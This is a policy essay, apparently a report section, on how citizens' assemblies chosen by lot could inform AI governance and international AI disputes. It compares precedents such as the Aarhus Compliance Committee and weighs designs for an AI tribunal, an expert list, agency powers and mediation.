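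DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* calls these company exercises useful building blocks but finds three weaknesses. The companies choose the questions, so a company might ask how friendly its chatbot should be, for example, but is much less likely to ask whether to build the next model. The companies can also ignore the answers, and some of the exercises exclude people who know little about AI.

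California's exercise was more ambitious but gave weaker evidence of public opinion. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that drew the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. These views may well be popular, but people who already worried about AI had the most reason to take part.

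National assemblies on AI may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee on AI recommended one in its first report, which Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report* dates to December 2025. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and its vice-chair urged the government to act (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent assembly on AI. The proposal came from a meeting of stakeholders, not from residents chosen by lot.

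### Selecting people from the whole world

Organisers cannot simply post letters to a random sample of humanity, because many countries have no usable list of addresses. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis started with places instead:

1. A computer drew 100 points on a map of the world, with densely populated areas more likely to come up.
2. A local organisation near each point recruited a handful of candidates, often by approaching people in the street or at home. This produced about 675 candidates.
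3. A second lottery chose 100 of them, with quotas for sex, age, education and views on climate change.

This method gives each part of the world roughly its fair share of members but leaves most countries with none. In an assembly of 100, a country with 0.4% of the world's population, such as Malaysia, would have about a one-in-three chance of getting a member. If the assembly considered a dispute between Malaysia and the United States over an image generator, it would probably include about four Americans and no Malaysians. Organisers could reserve seats for both countries, but the group would no longer reflect the world's population.

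Relying on local organisations also makes the lottery less random. A recruiter in a market will meet different people from one who knocks on doors, and may avoid those who look busy or unfriendly.

Language caused further problems once the members met online. Speakers had to pause for interpreters, who sometimes lacked the time to convey context or nuance. The quality of interpretation varied and the organisers could not translate all of the learning materials, so English speakers had easier access to information. The materials may also have steered members towards cutting emissions and away from adapting to a hotter climate, although adaptation matters more to many poor communities.

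The Global Assembly presented a declaration at the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, but negotiators were not required to respond, and the declaration had little visible effect on the talks. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that a permanent successor was due to start work on AI in early 2026, but the successor is not known to have issued any recommendations on it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a global assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both AI companies and governments.

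### How many recommendations governments adopt

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had a much stronger mandate than any assembly on AI. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. Its 150 members had to find socially fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

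The convention made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and accepted the other 146. But ministers and parliament later changed many of them. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in less than four hours. The law passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most routes.

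Whether that proposal counts as adopted depends on whether partial adoption is included. The government said that it was carrying out about 100 of the proposals, wholly or partly. Reporterre, an environmental news site, found that only about 10% had survived without being weakened. Both figures can be correct, because a shorter limit on flights is partly what the convention asked for. Both also give a public information campaign the same weight as a compulsory programme of home insulation. In February 2021, the members rated the government's use of their proposals at 3.3 out of 10 on average.

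Ireland's assembly on abortion had a clearer outcome. In 2017 a majority of its members recommended legalising abortion, parliament put the constitutional ban to a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove it. The main question had a yes-or-no answer, so ministers had less room to weaken the recommendation. An assembly on AI would be harder to ignore if its commissioner asked a specific question, such as whether schools may use software that infers pupils' emotions, than if the commissioner asked for a general vision.

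Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by one of the consultancies that ran Belgium's panel, says that the members produced a vision of what is desirable in AI instead of a list of recommendations. The organisers reasonably feared that technical recommendations would soon be out of date, but it is almost impossible to check whether a government has followed advice as vague as "leave no one behind".

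### Control of the question and the experts

Petit and Oleart attended every session of the Belgian panel and of a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they accuse both panels of "citizenwashing", or using a show of public participation to make existing policy look legitimate.

Some of the critics' evidence is strong. The European Commission asked its 150 participants what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which made it hard for them to answer that Europe should not develop such worlds. An expert from the carmaker Renault spoke to them, and the organisers showed a promotional film about the company's virtual world without offering a critical view. In Belgium, more than 40 experts took part, but trade unions and critical groups working on data rights and labour were absent. The organisers also changed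 their choice of experts for the last weekend because they thought the members had become too negative about AI.

That last decision makes one of the Belgian results hard to interpret. On a five-point scale, the members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 before the panel to 3.8 after it. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or responded to a set of speakers friendlier to AI. The Swiss members also became more favourable to AI. Their main introduction to the subject came from a professor at EPFL's AI centre, which had organised the assembly. Their proposals included lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. The members rated EPFL's neutrality very highly, but they had no other introduction for comparison.

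Petit and Oleart go too far, however, when they conclude that the panels served to build support for policies that suit large technology companies. The Belgian members wrote that monopolies in AI could not last and were a danger to democracy, and they suggested a tax on robots to pay for training. This would hardly have satisfied an organiser who wanted an endorsement of the industry. The same sources of bias affect parliamentary hearings and government consultations, where companies can often afford to attend more meetings than their critics.

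Organisers can reduce the problem. They could let companies, unions and campaign groups each nominate some of the speakers, require speakers to declare who pays them, and let members call additional speakers and change the question. These measures would not guarantee balance, but they would make it harder for a commissioner to get the answer it wanted.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such groups power even if the organisers are scrupulously fair. Petit and Oleart quote her as saying, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." She argues that people in a democracy should be able to see the laws they obey as their own. She calls assemblies a "shortcut" because everyone else would have to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose and cannot vote out.

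The Belgian figures illustrate her point. Members chosen by lottery resemble the public at first, but they then hear from experts and change their minds, while the public does not. If such a panel could approve a medical AI system that most Belgians still distrusted, it would be overruling the people it was meant to represent.

Defenders reply that this change is the purpose, since an assembly shows what people might think if they had the time and information. They also point out that assemblies nearly always advise and leave the decision to elected politicians. That answers Lafont's objection, which becomes more serious as an assembly gains power, but it brings back the problem of weak mandates, because politicians can ignore advice.

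A referendum avoids some of this difficulty by letting everyone vote on what the assembly proposes, as in Ireland. In 2005, voters in British Columbia, Canada, voted on a new electoral system designed by an assembly of 160 residents. Almost 58% supported it, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed.

Lafont herself accepts assemblies that inform public debate or challenge officials, as long as they do not replace the public's judgment. For that to work, the public has to hear about them. The Belgian members wrote in their report that they were surprised by how little interest the country's media had shown.

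## Linking citizens' assemblies to international decisions

Foreign governments can ignore a citizens' assembly even more easily than politicians at home can. No international court or treaty council has to read an assembly's conclusions, and no tribunal is known to have relied on them in a dispute between states. An assembly could still contribute at several points in such a dispute. Governments have tried some of these approaches outside AI, while others are only ideas.

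### Values, incidents, emergencies and reviews

Citizens' assemblies are much better at some of the tasks an AI dispute may require than at others. These tasks include stating what a society values, diagnosing an incident, choosing an emergency response, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

Citizens' assemblies are probably best at stating values. People need no technical training to say how much risk to patients they would accept in return for cheaper medicine, and an assembly gives them time to think about it. But a cross-border dispute involves at least two societies. An assembly in Lisbon can work out what Portuguese people would accept, but it has no authority to say what Spaniards should accept.

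Diagnosing an incident takes specialists who can start immediately. An assembly meets on scattered weekends, and someone may have deleted the logs before it convenes. The evidence may also be too sensitive to share with an assembly, as the full transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's July incident were.

An assembly is also too slow to choose an emergency response. Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its first notice to X, whereas the Belgian panel on AI met between February and April. But an assembly could set limits on emergency responses in advance. It might conclude that a regulator should be allowed to cut off a foreign AI service immediately to save lives but not to protect a local competitor, and that any block should lapse after 30 days unless a judge renews it. Two countries could write such limits into an agreement.

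After the emergency, an assembly could compare what officials did with those limits. It would need investigators to establish the facts, which are hard to separate from values. An engineer who reports that a system is "safe enough" has already decided how much harm is tolerable. Investigators should therefore report how often the system fails and what happens when it does, and leave the assembly to decide whether that is acceptable.

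### What a domestic decision cannot excuse

Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. A citizens' assembly's recommendation, which has less legal force than a law, cannot justify a breach either.

Even a vote of the whole electorate does not release a government from a treaty. In February 2014 Swiss voters narrowly approved limits on immigration that conflicted with Switzerland's agreement with the EU on free movement. The EU refused to renegotiate, and in 2016 the Swiss parliament passed a much milder law. A government that wants to do what its citizens ask without breaking a treaty has to renegotiate it, leave it, or find a measure it allows. It is far easier to consult an assembly before ratifying, when the government can still demand an exception.

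The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against Council of Europe states, often leaves states some room to decide moral questions themselves, which it calls the "margin of appreciation". In 2010 it ruled on complaints by three women who had travelled from Ireland to Britain for abortions. Most European states allowed abortion more widely than Ireland did, but the court accepted the Irish ban in two of the cases, partly because of the moral views that Irish voters had expressed in referendums. Ireland lost the third case because it had no procedure for a woman to find out whether her pregnancy was dangerous enough to qualify for a legal abortion.

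The court also looks at how carefully a country reached its decision. In 2013 it upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, giving weight to how closely parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. An assembly on AI could contribute to a similar record if parliament seriously considered its report.

Public disapproval is not always enough to justify a law. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that many people in Northern Ireland sincerely objected to sex between men, but still held that criminalizing it violated the right to private life. A citizens' assembly's vote would probably not save a policy that let police scan the faces of an unpopular minority. The court may be especially strict about new technology. When it ruled in 2008 that Britain could not keep the DNA of people it had never convicted, it said that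 a state claiming to be a pioneer in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance between the technology's benefits and private life.

### Advising a government before it negotiates

An assembly can most easily affect an international decision by advising its own government. This requires no change in international law, and it has precedents. In early 2021 about 150 Germans chosen by lot met online to discuss their country's role in the world, with the president of the German parliament as patron. Belgium's AI panel was also meant to inform European policy.

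Diplomats can trade away an assembly's conclusions in private, and they may also exploit them in negotiations. The political scientist Robert Putnam pointed out in 1988 that negotiators can gain by showing that people at home would reject a concession. If two governments each had an assembly that made one absolute demand, they would have less room to agree than before. Assemblies would be more useful if they ranked several outcomes and explained which conditions matter most. Each government could then report back on what it had given up and why.

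### Evidence of public morals or accepted risk

A government could also use an assembly's findings to defend a rule under the public morals exception in trade law. No WTO panel is known to have considered such evidence, though the EU's use of legislative history in the seal case suggests that a panel would at least look at it.

The other side would attack the process by asking who chose the speakers and whether the government convened the assembly only after someone complained. An assembly that met before the government drafted the rule would be more convincing, especially if the organisers had published all the briefing materials. The government should also commission a large survey to show how many people share the assembly's reasons.

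This evidence can also weaken a government's own case. Suppose Brazil's assembly had said that schools could use software that infers pupils' emotions if parents consented. Japan would cite this as proof that Brazil could address its moral concern without a ban.

The WTO's agreement on food safety requires risk assessments but lets each government choose how much protection it wants. By analogy, a citizens' assembly could support a very cautious AI rule by showing that people would give up some benefits to avoid a small chance of disaster, though it could not show how large that chance is.

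### Submissions to a forum

An assembly might instead address the forum directly, but the major forums differ in how far they allow this. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted more than 200 written submissions before its 2025 opinion on climate change, many of them from communities, universities and campaign groups. WTO panels may accept unsolicited briefs but do not have to consider them. In a 2000 case about a French asbestos ban, the WTO's Appellate Body invited outsiders to apply to submit briefs, but it turned down every application after many governments protested.

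The ICJ does not add statements from campaign groups to the case file, although in advisory cases it lets judges and governments consult those from international groups. An assembly would do better to have a friendly government attach the assembly's report to its own arguments. Because an assembly normally dissolves once it has reported, the organisers would also need to have the members choose spokespeople before then. Otherwise, nobody would have authority to answer a judge's questions.

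Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, has done much of the design work on linking citizens to international AI talks. In 2024 it set out five templates:

1. Citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports.
2. Organisers convene an independent global assembly on AI.
3. Communities around the world hold their own dialogues, and someone combines the results.
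4. Large numbers of people contribute and respond to ideas through an online platform.
5. Organisers add AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects.

None of these was meant for settling disputes, but citizens who can review a summit could probably also review a ruling. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a similar exercise by the nonprofit, the People's Panel on AI, whose members spent four days following the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and questioning experts who had taken part. It also describes community dialogues that had a practical result. In 2025, teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions about AI for the UK education ministry. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and the government changed its standards for generative AI in schools.

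### The citizens' track

Connected by Data and its partners now want a permanent "citizens' track" in international AI governance. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper summary, Davies asks leaders of the institutions involved to create "docking points", or fixed places where they must hear and consider the results of public deliberation. For the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Davies suggests letting a transnational assembly contribute to the agenda and speak in the main meeting. The organisers would track what happened to the assembly's input, and affected communities would help review whether governments had kept any commitments they made.

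The white paper came out on 6 July 2026, the day the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. It accompanied a collection of more than 80 cases of public participation on AI, involving over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries (University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026)). Many of these cases were not assemblies with members chosen by lot, so the total is evidence of wide interest but not of what the world's population thinks.

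Davies' main precedent is a global assembly of 100 people on climate and food, developed with the Brazilian government for the 2025 UN climate conference. Its members spent more than 40 hours learning and made recommendations. Brazil's involvement is good evidence that a host government will work with such an assembly, but Davies names no decision at the conference that changed because of it.

A more basic limit of the citizens' track as a way into disputes is that the Geneva meeting has no power to decide a case. The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and it produced a summary of discussions. The track would give people access to those discussions, which could still matter if they later led to a treaty with its own forum.

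Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) acknowledged that the next stage also had no dedicated budget at the end of July, although the campaign hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Dialogue. In September, Citizens' Track on AI was running workshops to design a toolkit for these assemblies. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, and Switzerland will host an AI summit the same year (Global Network Initiative).

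### Public complaints under the Aarhus Convention

Environmental law already has an international body that takes complaints from the public. The 1998 Aarhus Convention gives people rights to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge those decisions in court. Its parties are the EU and more than 40 states, nearly all in Europe and Central Asia. The convention required them to involve the public in reviewing compliance, and in 2002 they created the body that does this, a Compliance Committee of nine independent members (Clement, in *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*).

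A case usually proceeds as follows:

1. A person or group sends a written complaint that a party has broken the convention. Governments and the convention's secretariat can also start cases.
2. The committee decides whether to accept the complaint. It rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive or "manifestly unreasonable", including trivial ones (Landmark Chambers' *Practical Guide to Aarhus* (2013)). It also asks whether the complainant tried the national courts first.
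3. The government has up to five months to respond, and the committee normally holds a hearing.
4. The committee issues findings and, if it finds a breach, recommends changes.
5. The government can accept these immediately. Otherwise they go to the Meeting of the Parties, held every four years, which has nearly always endorsed them by consensus.
6. The government submits a plan and progress reports, and the committee checks them. The draft decision on the Netherlands for the 2025 meeting, for example, asked for a plan by July 2026 and reports in October 2027 and October 2028.

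The committee usually examines whether people had a fair chance to be heard. In a 2026 complaint, a resident of the Outer Hebrides says that a Scottish council received 860 objections to an electricity substation but heard only two objectors at its meeting. Landmark Chambers' *Fresh Aarhus Challenges* calls the alleged breach "absurd", though two of the blog's regular authors have represented the UK before the committee. A ruling for the resident would not decide whether the island needs a substation. A similar body for AI could likewise find that a government had failed to consult people about a system without judging the system itself.

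The committee's findings are not directly binding, but Barritt and Leino-Sandberg explain that once the parties endorse them, they count as evidence of how the states understand the convention. Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, counts more than 90 findings on public complaints and credits them with limits on the cost of environmental litigation in the UK, better public participation in Czech impact assessments, and wider rights for campaign groups to challenge EU institutions and German authorities. The EU changed its rules in 2021 and again in 2025 in response to findings against it (*Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*). Bechtel works for ClientEarth, which campaigns through the law, but these are concrete legal changes, and few other forums open to individuals have produced as many.

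But the process is very slow. In March 2025 the committee was still deciding complaints from 2015 to 2017, with two full-time staff to help its unpaid members. Some governments also take years to comply. The UK has still not fully dealt with findings on legal costs from complaints made in 2013, according to No5 (2026), a set of barristers' chambers.

Governments' support for the committee has also weakened. In October 2025 the committee issued findings on whether the British public had been able to take part in preparing the UK's main Brexit law. At the Meeting of the Parties a month later, several governments tried to delay endorsing recent findings. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg say the UK led this attempt and wanted to wait until 2029. Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) says the EU proposed the delay, until a special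 meeting in 2026, because governments had not had time to study the findings. The parties eventually postponed only the decision on the UK, but also agreed to review the committee's procedure. About $20,000 was available for the convention's work in 2026.

Article 19 of the Council of Europe's AI convention offers a starting point for a similar committee. It asks parties to ensure, as appropriate, that public discussion covers important questions about AI. The parties could create a committee to hear complaints that a government had not done so, and members of a citizens' assembly could then complain if their government refused to consider their report. The Aarhus record suggests that the committee would need guaranteed funding and deadlines from the start.

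### A joint assembly from the disputing countries

Two governments could convene one assembly with members from both countries and ask it for advice on the value question. This is still only an idea for legal disputes, but multinational panels have been run before. In 2021 and 2022 the EU held four panels of about 200 people each, drawn from all its member states and working through interpreters.

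Both governments in a dispute would have to agree on the assembly's question, speakers and budget, and either could refuse. The assembly would also need a forum that could use its answer. A court would have difficulty using it, because a court has to apply the law even if most people on both sides would prefer something else. The parties can ask the ICJ to decide on the basis of fairness instead, but no states have ever done so. Conciliation would fit better, because a commission could include the assembly's advice in its proposed terms without changing what the law requires.

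### Reviewing how a ruling is carried out

An assembly could also check whether a government had done what a forum ordered. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had something similar since 2019, a permanent citizens' council that follows what parliament does with the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. After an international committee first found Ireland in non-compliance with the Aarhus Convention, Ireland asked the public to comment on its draft plan for carrying out the findings (Government of Ireland's *Consultation on the draft Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (ACCC) Plan of Action* (2022)). That was an open consultation, and no government is known to have asked an assembly chosen by lot to review an international ruling.

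Such a review could find failures that officials miss or prefer to overlook. If a forum ordered a company to remove fake sexual images within a day, the company might report that it had set up the required complaints form. An assembly could ask women who had used the form whether anyone answered. It would also need a right to see the company's figures, because otherwise the company could show it only that the form exists.

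Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, suggest a much larger role for a global assembly. They compare the AI race to a hunt in which everyone does best by cooperating to catch a stag, but anyone who stops trusting the others will chase a hare instead. The United States and China could both slow down if each believed the other was doing so. This would require verification and a witness both sides trust. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by the AI companies could reassure a rival government.

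An assembly would itself depend on such evaluators, and this is its weak point. Its members could not inspect a data centre or tell whether a company had hidden a training run, and their independence would not make a bad inspection more reliable. They could, however, judge whether an agreed pace was acceptable, or whether a government's excuse for exceeding it was convincing.

### Two assemblies on one river

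Suppose Spain lets an AI system control the dams on a river that flows into Portugal. In a storm, the system can open the gates within two minutes, while human operators take half an hour. It protects Spanish towns near the reservoirs, but it floods Portuguese farmland more often.

Each country holds an assembly of 100 people. The Spanish members approve the system by 78 votes to 22, because they think nobody should drown while an operator decides. The Portuguese members reject it by 71 to 29, because they believe a machine should never flood a neighbour's land without a person's approval.

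The two governments should first separate the parts of the disagreement:

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| How many lives does the faster response save, and how often do the fields flood? | A neutral engineer with access to the system's records |
| Did Spain have to consult Portugal, and is the damage serious enough to be unlawful? | Arbitrators or a court |
| How much flooding is acceptable to save lives, and must a person approve each release? | People in both countries |

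They should then check whether the assemblies really disagree. Perhaps the Spanish members heard mainly from rescue workers and the Portuguese members mainly from farmers. Giving both groups the engineer's report and asking them the same question might remove some of the difference.

If it did not, the governments could hold a joint assembly. Allocating seats by population would give Spain about 82 of 100, enough to outvote Portugal every time. In a dispute between two states, it would be fairer to give each country 50 seats and require a majority of each country's members to approve a recommendation. The members might agree that the system can open the gates by itself up to a certain flow, that an operator has to approve anything larger, and that Spain will compensate the farmers in either case.

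They might also fail to agree, and then the law would have to settle the matter. Spain could not use its assembly's vote to excuse serious damage in Portugal, and Portugal could not use its assembly's vote to ban a system in Spain if Spain had taken reasonable steps to prevent serious harm. With a chatbot, each country could follow its own assembly and block or allow the service at home. They could not do this with a shared river, so one assembly would have to lose at least part of what it wanted.

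If Spain had never consulted Portuguese residents about the dams, they might also be able to complain to the Aarhus committee. In March 2025 the committee adopted findings and recommendations in a case about the Portuguese public's chance to take part in Spain's decision to extend the life of the Almaraz nuclear plant (Council of the European Union's *Draft Position Paper of the EU and its Member States*). A similar complaint could lead to a proper consultation, though perhaps not for many years.

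### Countries that hold no free assemblies

All of these links favour countries where people can criticise their government. Choosing an assembly's members by lottery does not by itself make them free to do so. In 2005 the Chinese township of Zeguo asked a random sample of residents to rank 30 proposed building projects, then funded those they ranked highest. This seems to have had a real effect on local spending. But residents asked to judge China's military AI in the same way could hardly have recommended stopping it.

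A forum could accept any assembly's report only if independent observers watched the lottery, members could call critical speakers, and the organisers published the dissenting views. A government that could not meet these conditions could still argue its case in the usual way. The forum should not treat the lack of an assembly as proof that the country's people have no objection, because that would punish them for their government's restrictions.

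A global assembly would include some of these people, but recruiting them could put them in danger. In an assembly of 100 that reflected the world's population, about 17 members would be Chinese. They might repeat the official position out of fear, and the other members could not tell whether they meant it. Organisers could let them vote secretly and withhold their names, but withholding names makes it harder to show that the lottery was honest. The Chinese government would also have to tolerate the recruitment, and it would be unlikely to trust a proposal that Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, helped to write.

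The Aarhus Convention forbids governments from punishing or harassing people for using their rights under it. Since 2022, a special rapporteur has been able to intervene quickly on behalf of people under threat. These protections are useful only while a government wants to stay in the convention. In 2021 Belarus dissolved Ecohome, an environmental group that had brought complaints to the convention's compliance committee. The parties voted to suspend Belarus's special rights and privileges unless it reversed the dissolution, and Belarus left the convention the following year.

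## A new AI tribunal or existing institutions

Governments could create a tribunal that hears only AI disputes, but a state that expected to lose could refuse to join it, just as it can stay out of the existing courts. Specialised courts and rules in other fields have also attracted few cases. A smaller step, such as a shared list of AI experts for any forum to use, would probably achieve more in the next few years and would need much less agreement.

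### Four designs

| Design | What governments would have to do | Closest precedent | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new AI tribunal | Negotiate a treaty, elect judges and pay for them | International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | Fewer than 40 cases since 1996 |
| An AI chamber or expert list within an existing body | Agree to use it, usually case by case | The Permanent Court of Arbitration's space rules | No publicly known case since 2011 |
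| Dispute powers for a specialised agency | Create an AI agency, or extend the powers of an existing one | The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | About ten cases since the 1940s, one of them decided on the merits |
| Separate forums, as now | Nothing | Today's courts, trade panels and arbitrators | No known ruling in an AI dispute between states |

The low numbers are a reason not to build an expensive court on the assumption that it will get cases. These bodies may still be useful, because a government may settle early to avoid a case.

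### A new AI tribunal

A new tribunal could build up a consistent set of rulings and have judges who understand the technology. Its founders could also let it hear claims against companies, which the ICJ cannot do.

The clearest call for something like an AI tribunal comes from *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by an expert group at the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It proposes "efficient and authoritative" mediation and arbitration across borders, with binding procedures open to governments, companies, researchers and the public. It cites as models the WTO and the York–Antwerp Rules, which shipowners and cargo owners use to share certain losses at sea. It also calls for a UN platform on AI safety with a mandate from the General Assembly. The contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, who work for two of the groups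 that Washington accuses of improper distillation. The proposed forum could hear such a case. The paper does not explain how to persuade governments to accept binding decisions.

Even willing judges would need binding law to apply. The law of the sea tribunal has a treaty of 320 articles and still gets about one case a year, partly because states can choose the ICJ or arbitration instead. AI has no comparable treaty. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments have mostly made non-binding commitments on AI and have kept the final say over them, even where companies and campaign groups take part.

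A group of states can create new institutions without the participation of the state they accuse, as Ukraine's supporters have done. *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (Centre for International Law, 2026) reports that 36 countries and the EU backed the management committee of a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine in May 2026. The tribunal will try individual leaders, while a separate claims commission will decide on compensation. By the end of April, a register of damage had recorded more than 45,000 claims for that commission.

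A similar register would be useful after an AI disaster that harmed people in many countries, because victims could record their losses before anyone established who was responsible. Collecting the money would be harder. Estonia's government has pointed out that the Ukraine commission still needs a practical way to finance and pay compensation. An AI commission could avoid this problem if developers paid into a fund beforehand.

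### An AI chamber or a list of experts

An existing court could set up an AI chamber without a new treaty. The ICJ created a permanent chamber of seven judges for environmental disputes in 1993. No state brought a case to it in 13 years, and in 2006 the court stopped electing members to the chamber. States took their environmental disputes, including one over a Uruguayan pulp mill, to the full court instead.

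The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) adopted special rules for disputes about outer space in December 2011. Governments, international organisations and companies can all use them. The rules adapt ordinary arbitration in several ways that would also suit AI:

- The PCA keeps one list of arbitrators with relevant expertise and another of scientific and technical experts. The parties can choose people from outside the lists.
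- The arbitrators can ask the parties for a plain explanation of the technical background.
- If a party does not want to show secret material to its opponent, or even to the arbitrators, they can appoint a confidentiality adviser to examine it and report on specific questions.

A confidentiality adviser might make it possible to hear a case about military AI that neither government would otherwise allow.

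There is still no publicly known case under the space rules, although confidential ones may exist. Disputes about space activities do arise, however. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave the company Devas the use of satellite capacity, and Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a claim under an investment treaty. The PCA administered the case, and in 2020 the arbitrators awarded the shareholders $111 million. But they used general arbitration rules, because the treaty specified them.

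The space rules do not give anyone a right to sue, and they apply only if the parties choose them. Lawyers tend to copy the arbitration clause they used last time, so AI rules would probably also be chosen rarely unless governments wrote them into treaties, licences and public contracts. A list of experts is more likely to be used, even without the rules, because an ICJ judge, a trade panellist or a mediator could choose an expert from it without adopting any set of rules. The list would have to show which developers each expert had worked for.

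### Dispute powers for a specialised agency

The ICAO Council shows what an AI agency with power over disputes might look like. It consists of 36 governments, which the member states elect every three years. Each state accepted the council's authority over disputes when it joined the 1944 aviation treaty, so no state can stop a complaint by withholding consent. A council member cannot vote on its own dispute.

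The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has stronger remedies than most courts. If an airline ignores a final decision, every member state must bar the airline from its airspace. If a government ignores one, ICAO's assembly suspends that government's vote. An AI agency with similar powers could require its members to block a company's model until the company complied.

The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization avoided ruling on the merits of a dispute for about 80 years. Most cases were settled or lapsed. In 2017 Qatar complained that Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had closed their airspace to its aircraft. The four states objected to the council's jurisdiction, lost, appealed to the International Court of Justice and lost again in 2020. The governments ended their wider dispute in January 2021, before the council had decided whether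 the closures were lawful.

The council's finding against Russia over flight MH17 was its first decision on the merits. It came more than three years after the complaint, and Russia appealed to the ICJ in September 2025. Council members are government representatives who take instructions from their capitals, so the losing side can always say the vote was political. An AI agency could reduce this problem by letting independent adjudicators decide cases and leaving only penalties to its council.

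An agency can also ask a court to interpret its treaty instead of deciding the question itself. Employers and workers at the International Labour Organization had argued for years over whether its 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, which the text does not mention. The organisation asked the ICJ in November 2023, and the Centre for International Law reports that the court answered in May 2026 that it does. An AI agency could do the same with an ambiguous rule if the UN General Assembly authorised it to ask, but it would have to wait two or three years for an answer.

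### Mediation in Hong Kong

The International Organization for Mediation opened in Hong Kong in October 2025. China led its creation, and 33 states signed the founding convention in May 2025. Uzbekistan, Mozambique, Tajikistan and Liberia signed between March and May 2026. The organization offers mediation between states, between a state and a foreign investor, and between companies in international commercial disputes. It has no publicly known AI cases.

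Mediation could suit a dispute such as the one over distillation, where the law is unclear and both sides want something. A mediator might suggest that American companies share evidence about suspicious accounts, that Chinese regulators investigate them, and that Washington delay sanctions in the meantime. Neither government would have to admit breaking the law.

The organisation would be an awkward choice for that dispute. The United States has not signed its convention, and in 2020 it imposed sanctions on Teresa Cheng, then Hong Kong's justice secretary and now the organisation's secretary-general. It might work better for an Indonesian complaint about a Chinese chatbot, for example, if Indonesia trusted a mediator from an organisation based in China. The parties could also choose a mediator from a third country. No mediator could make a company hand over its logs, so an injured state would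 first need another way to find out what had happened.

### One central body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares centralised and scattered institutions in trade, the environment and other fields. It covers AI governance in general, but most of its arguments also apply to disputes.

A central body can be powerful enough to influence how other treaties are written. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the WTO's rules. Separate institutions, however, can work against each other for years. The ozone treaty encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

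Dealing with one body takes fewer people than dealing with several. A small country may not have enough diplomats to follow AI talks in Geneva, New York, Paris and Shanghai, and each institution has to compete for the same scarce AI specialists.

The main arguments against centralisation are that it is slow and that mistakes are hard to correct. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A strict central body may also fail to attract the states that matter most, while one weak enough to attract them may achieve little. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps before deciding whether to centralise.

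"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" uses the WTO as its main example of a powerful central body, but the WTO is now a better example of how such a body can fail. The paper appeared in February 2020, two months after the WTO lost its ability to hear new appeals because one government, the United States, had blocked appointments to its Appellate Body. A tribunal with authority over all AI disputes would be vulnerable to the same tactic unless its treaty let a majority fill vacancies.

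Klein and Patrick (2024) argue in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that the world will end up with several institutions in any case. Their paper, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this a "regime complex", meaning a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. They say it suits AI because different institutions can work on different problems at once, some bodies can include all states and others only a few like-minded ones, and cooperation can begin before there is a treaty.

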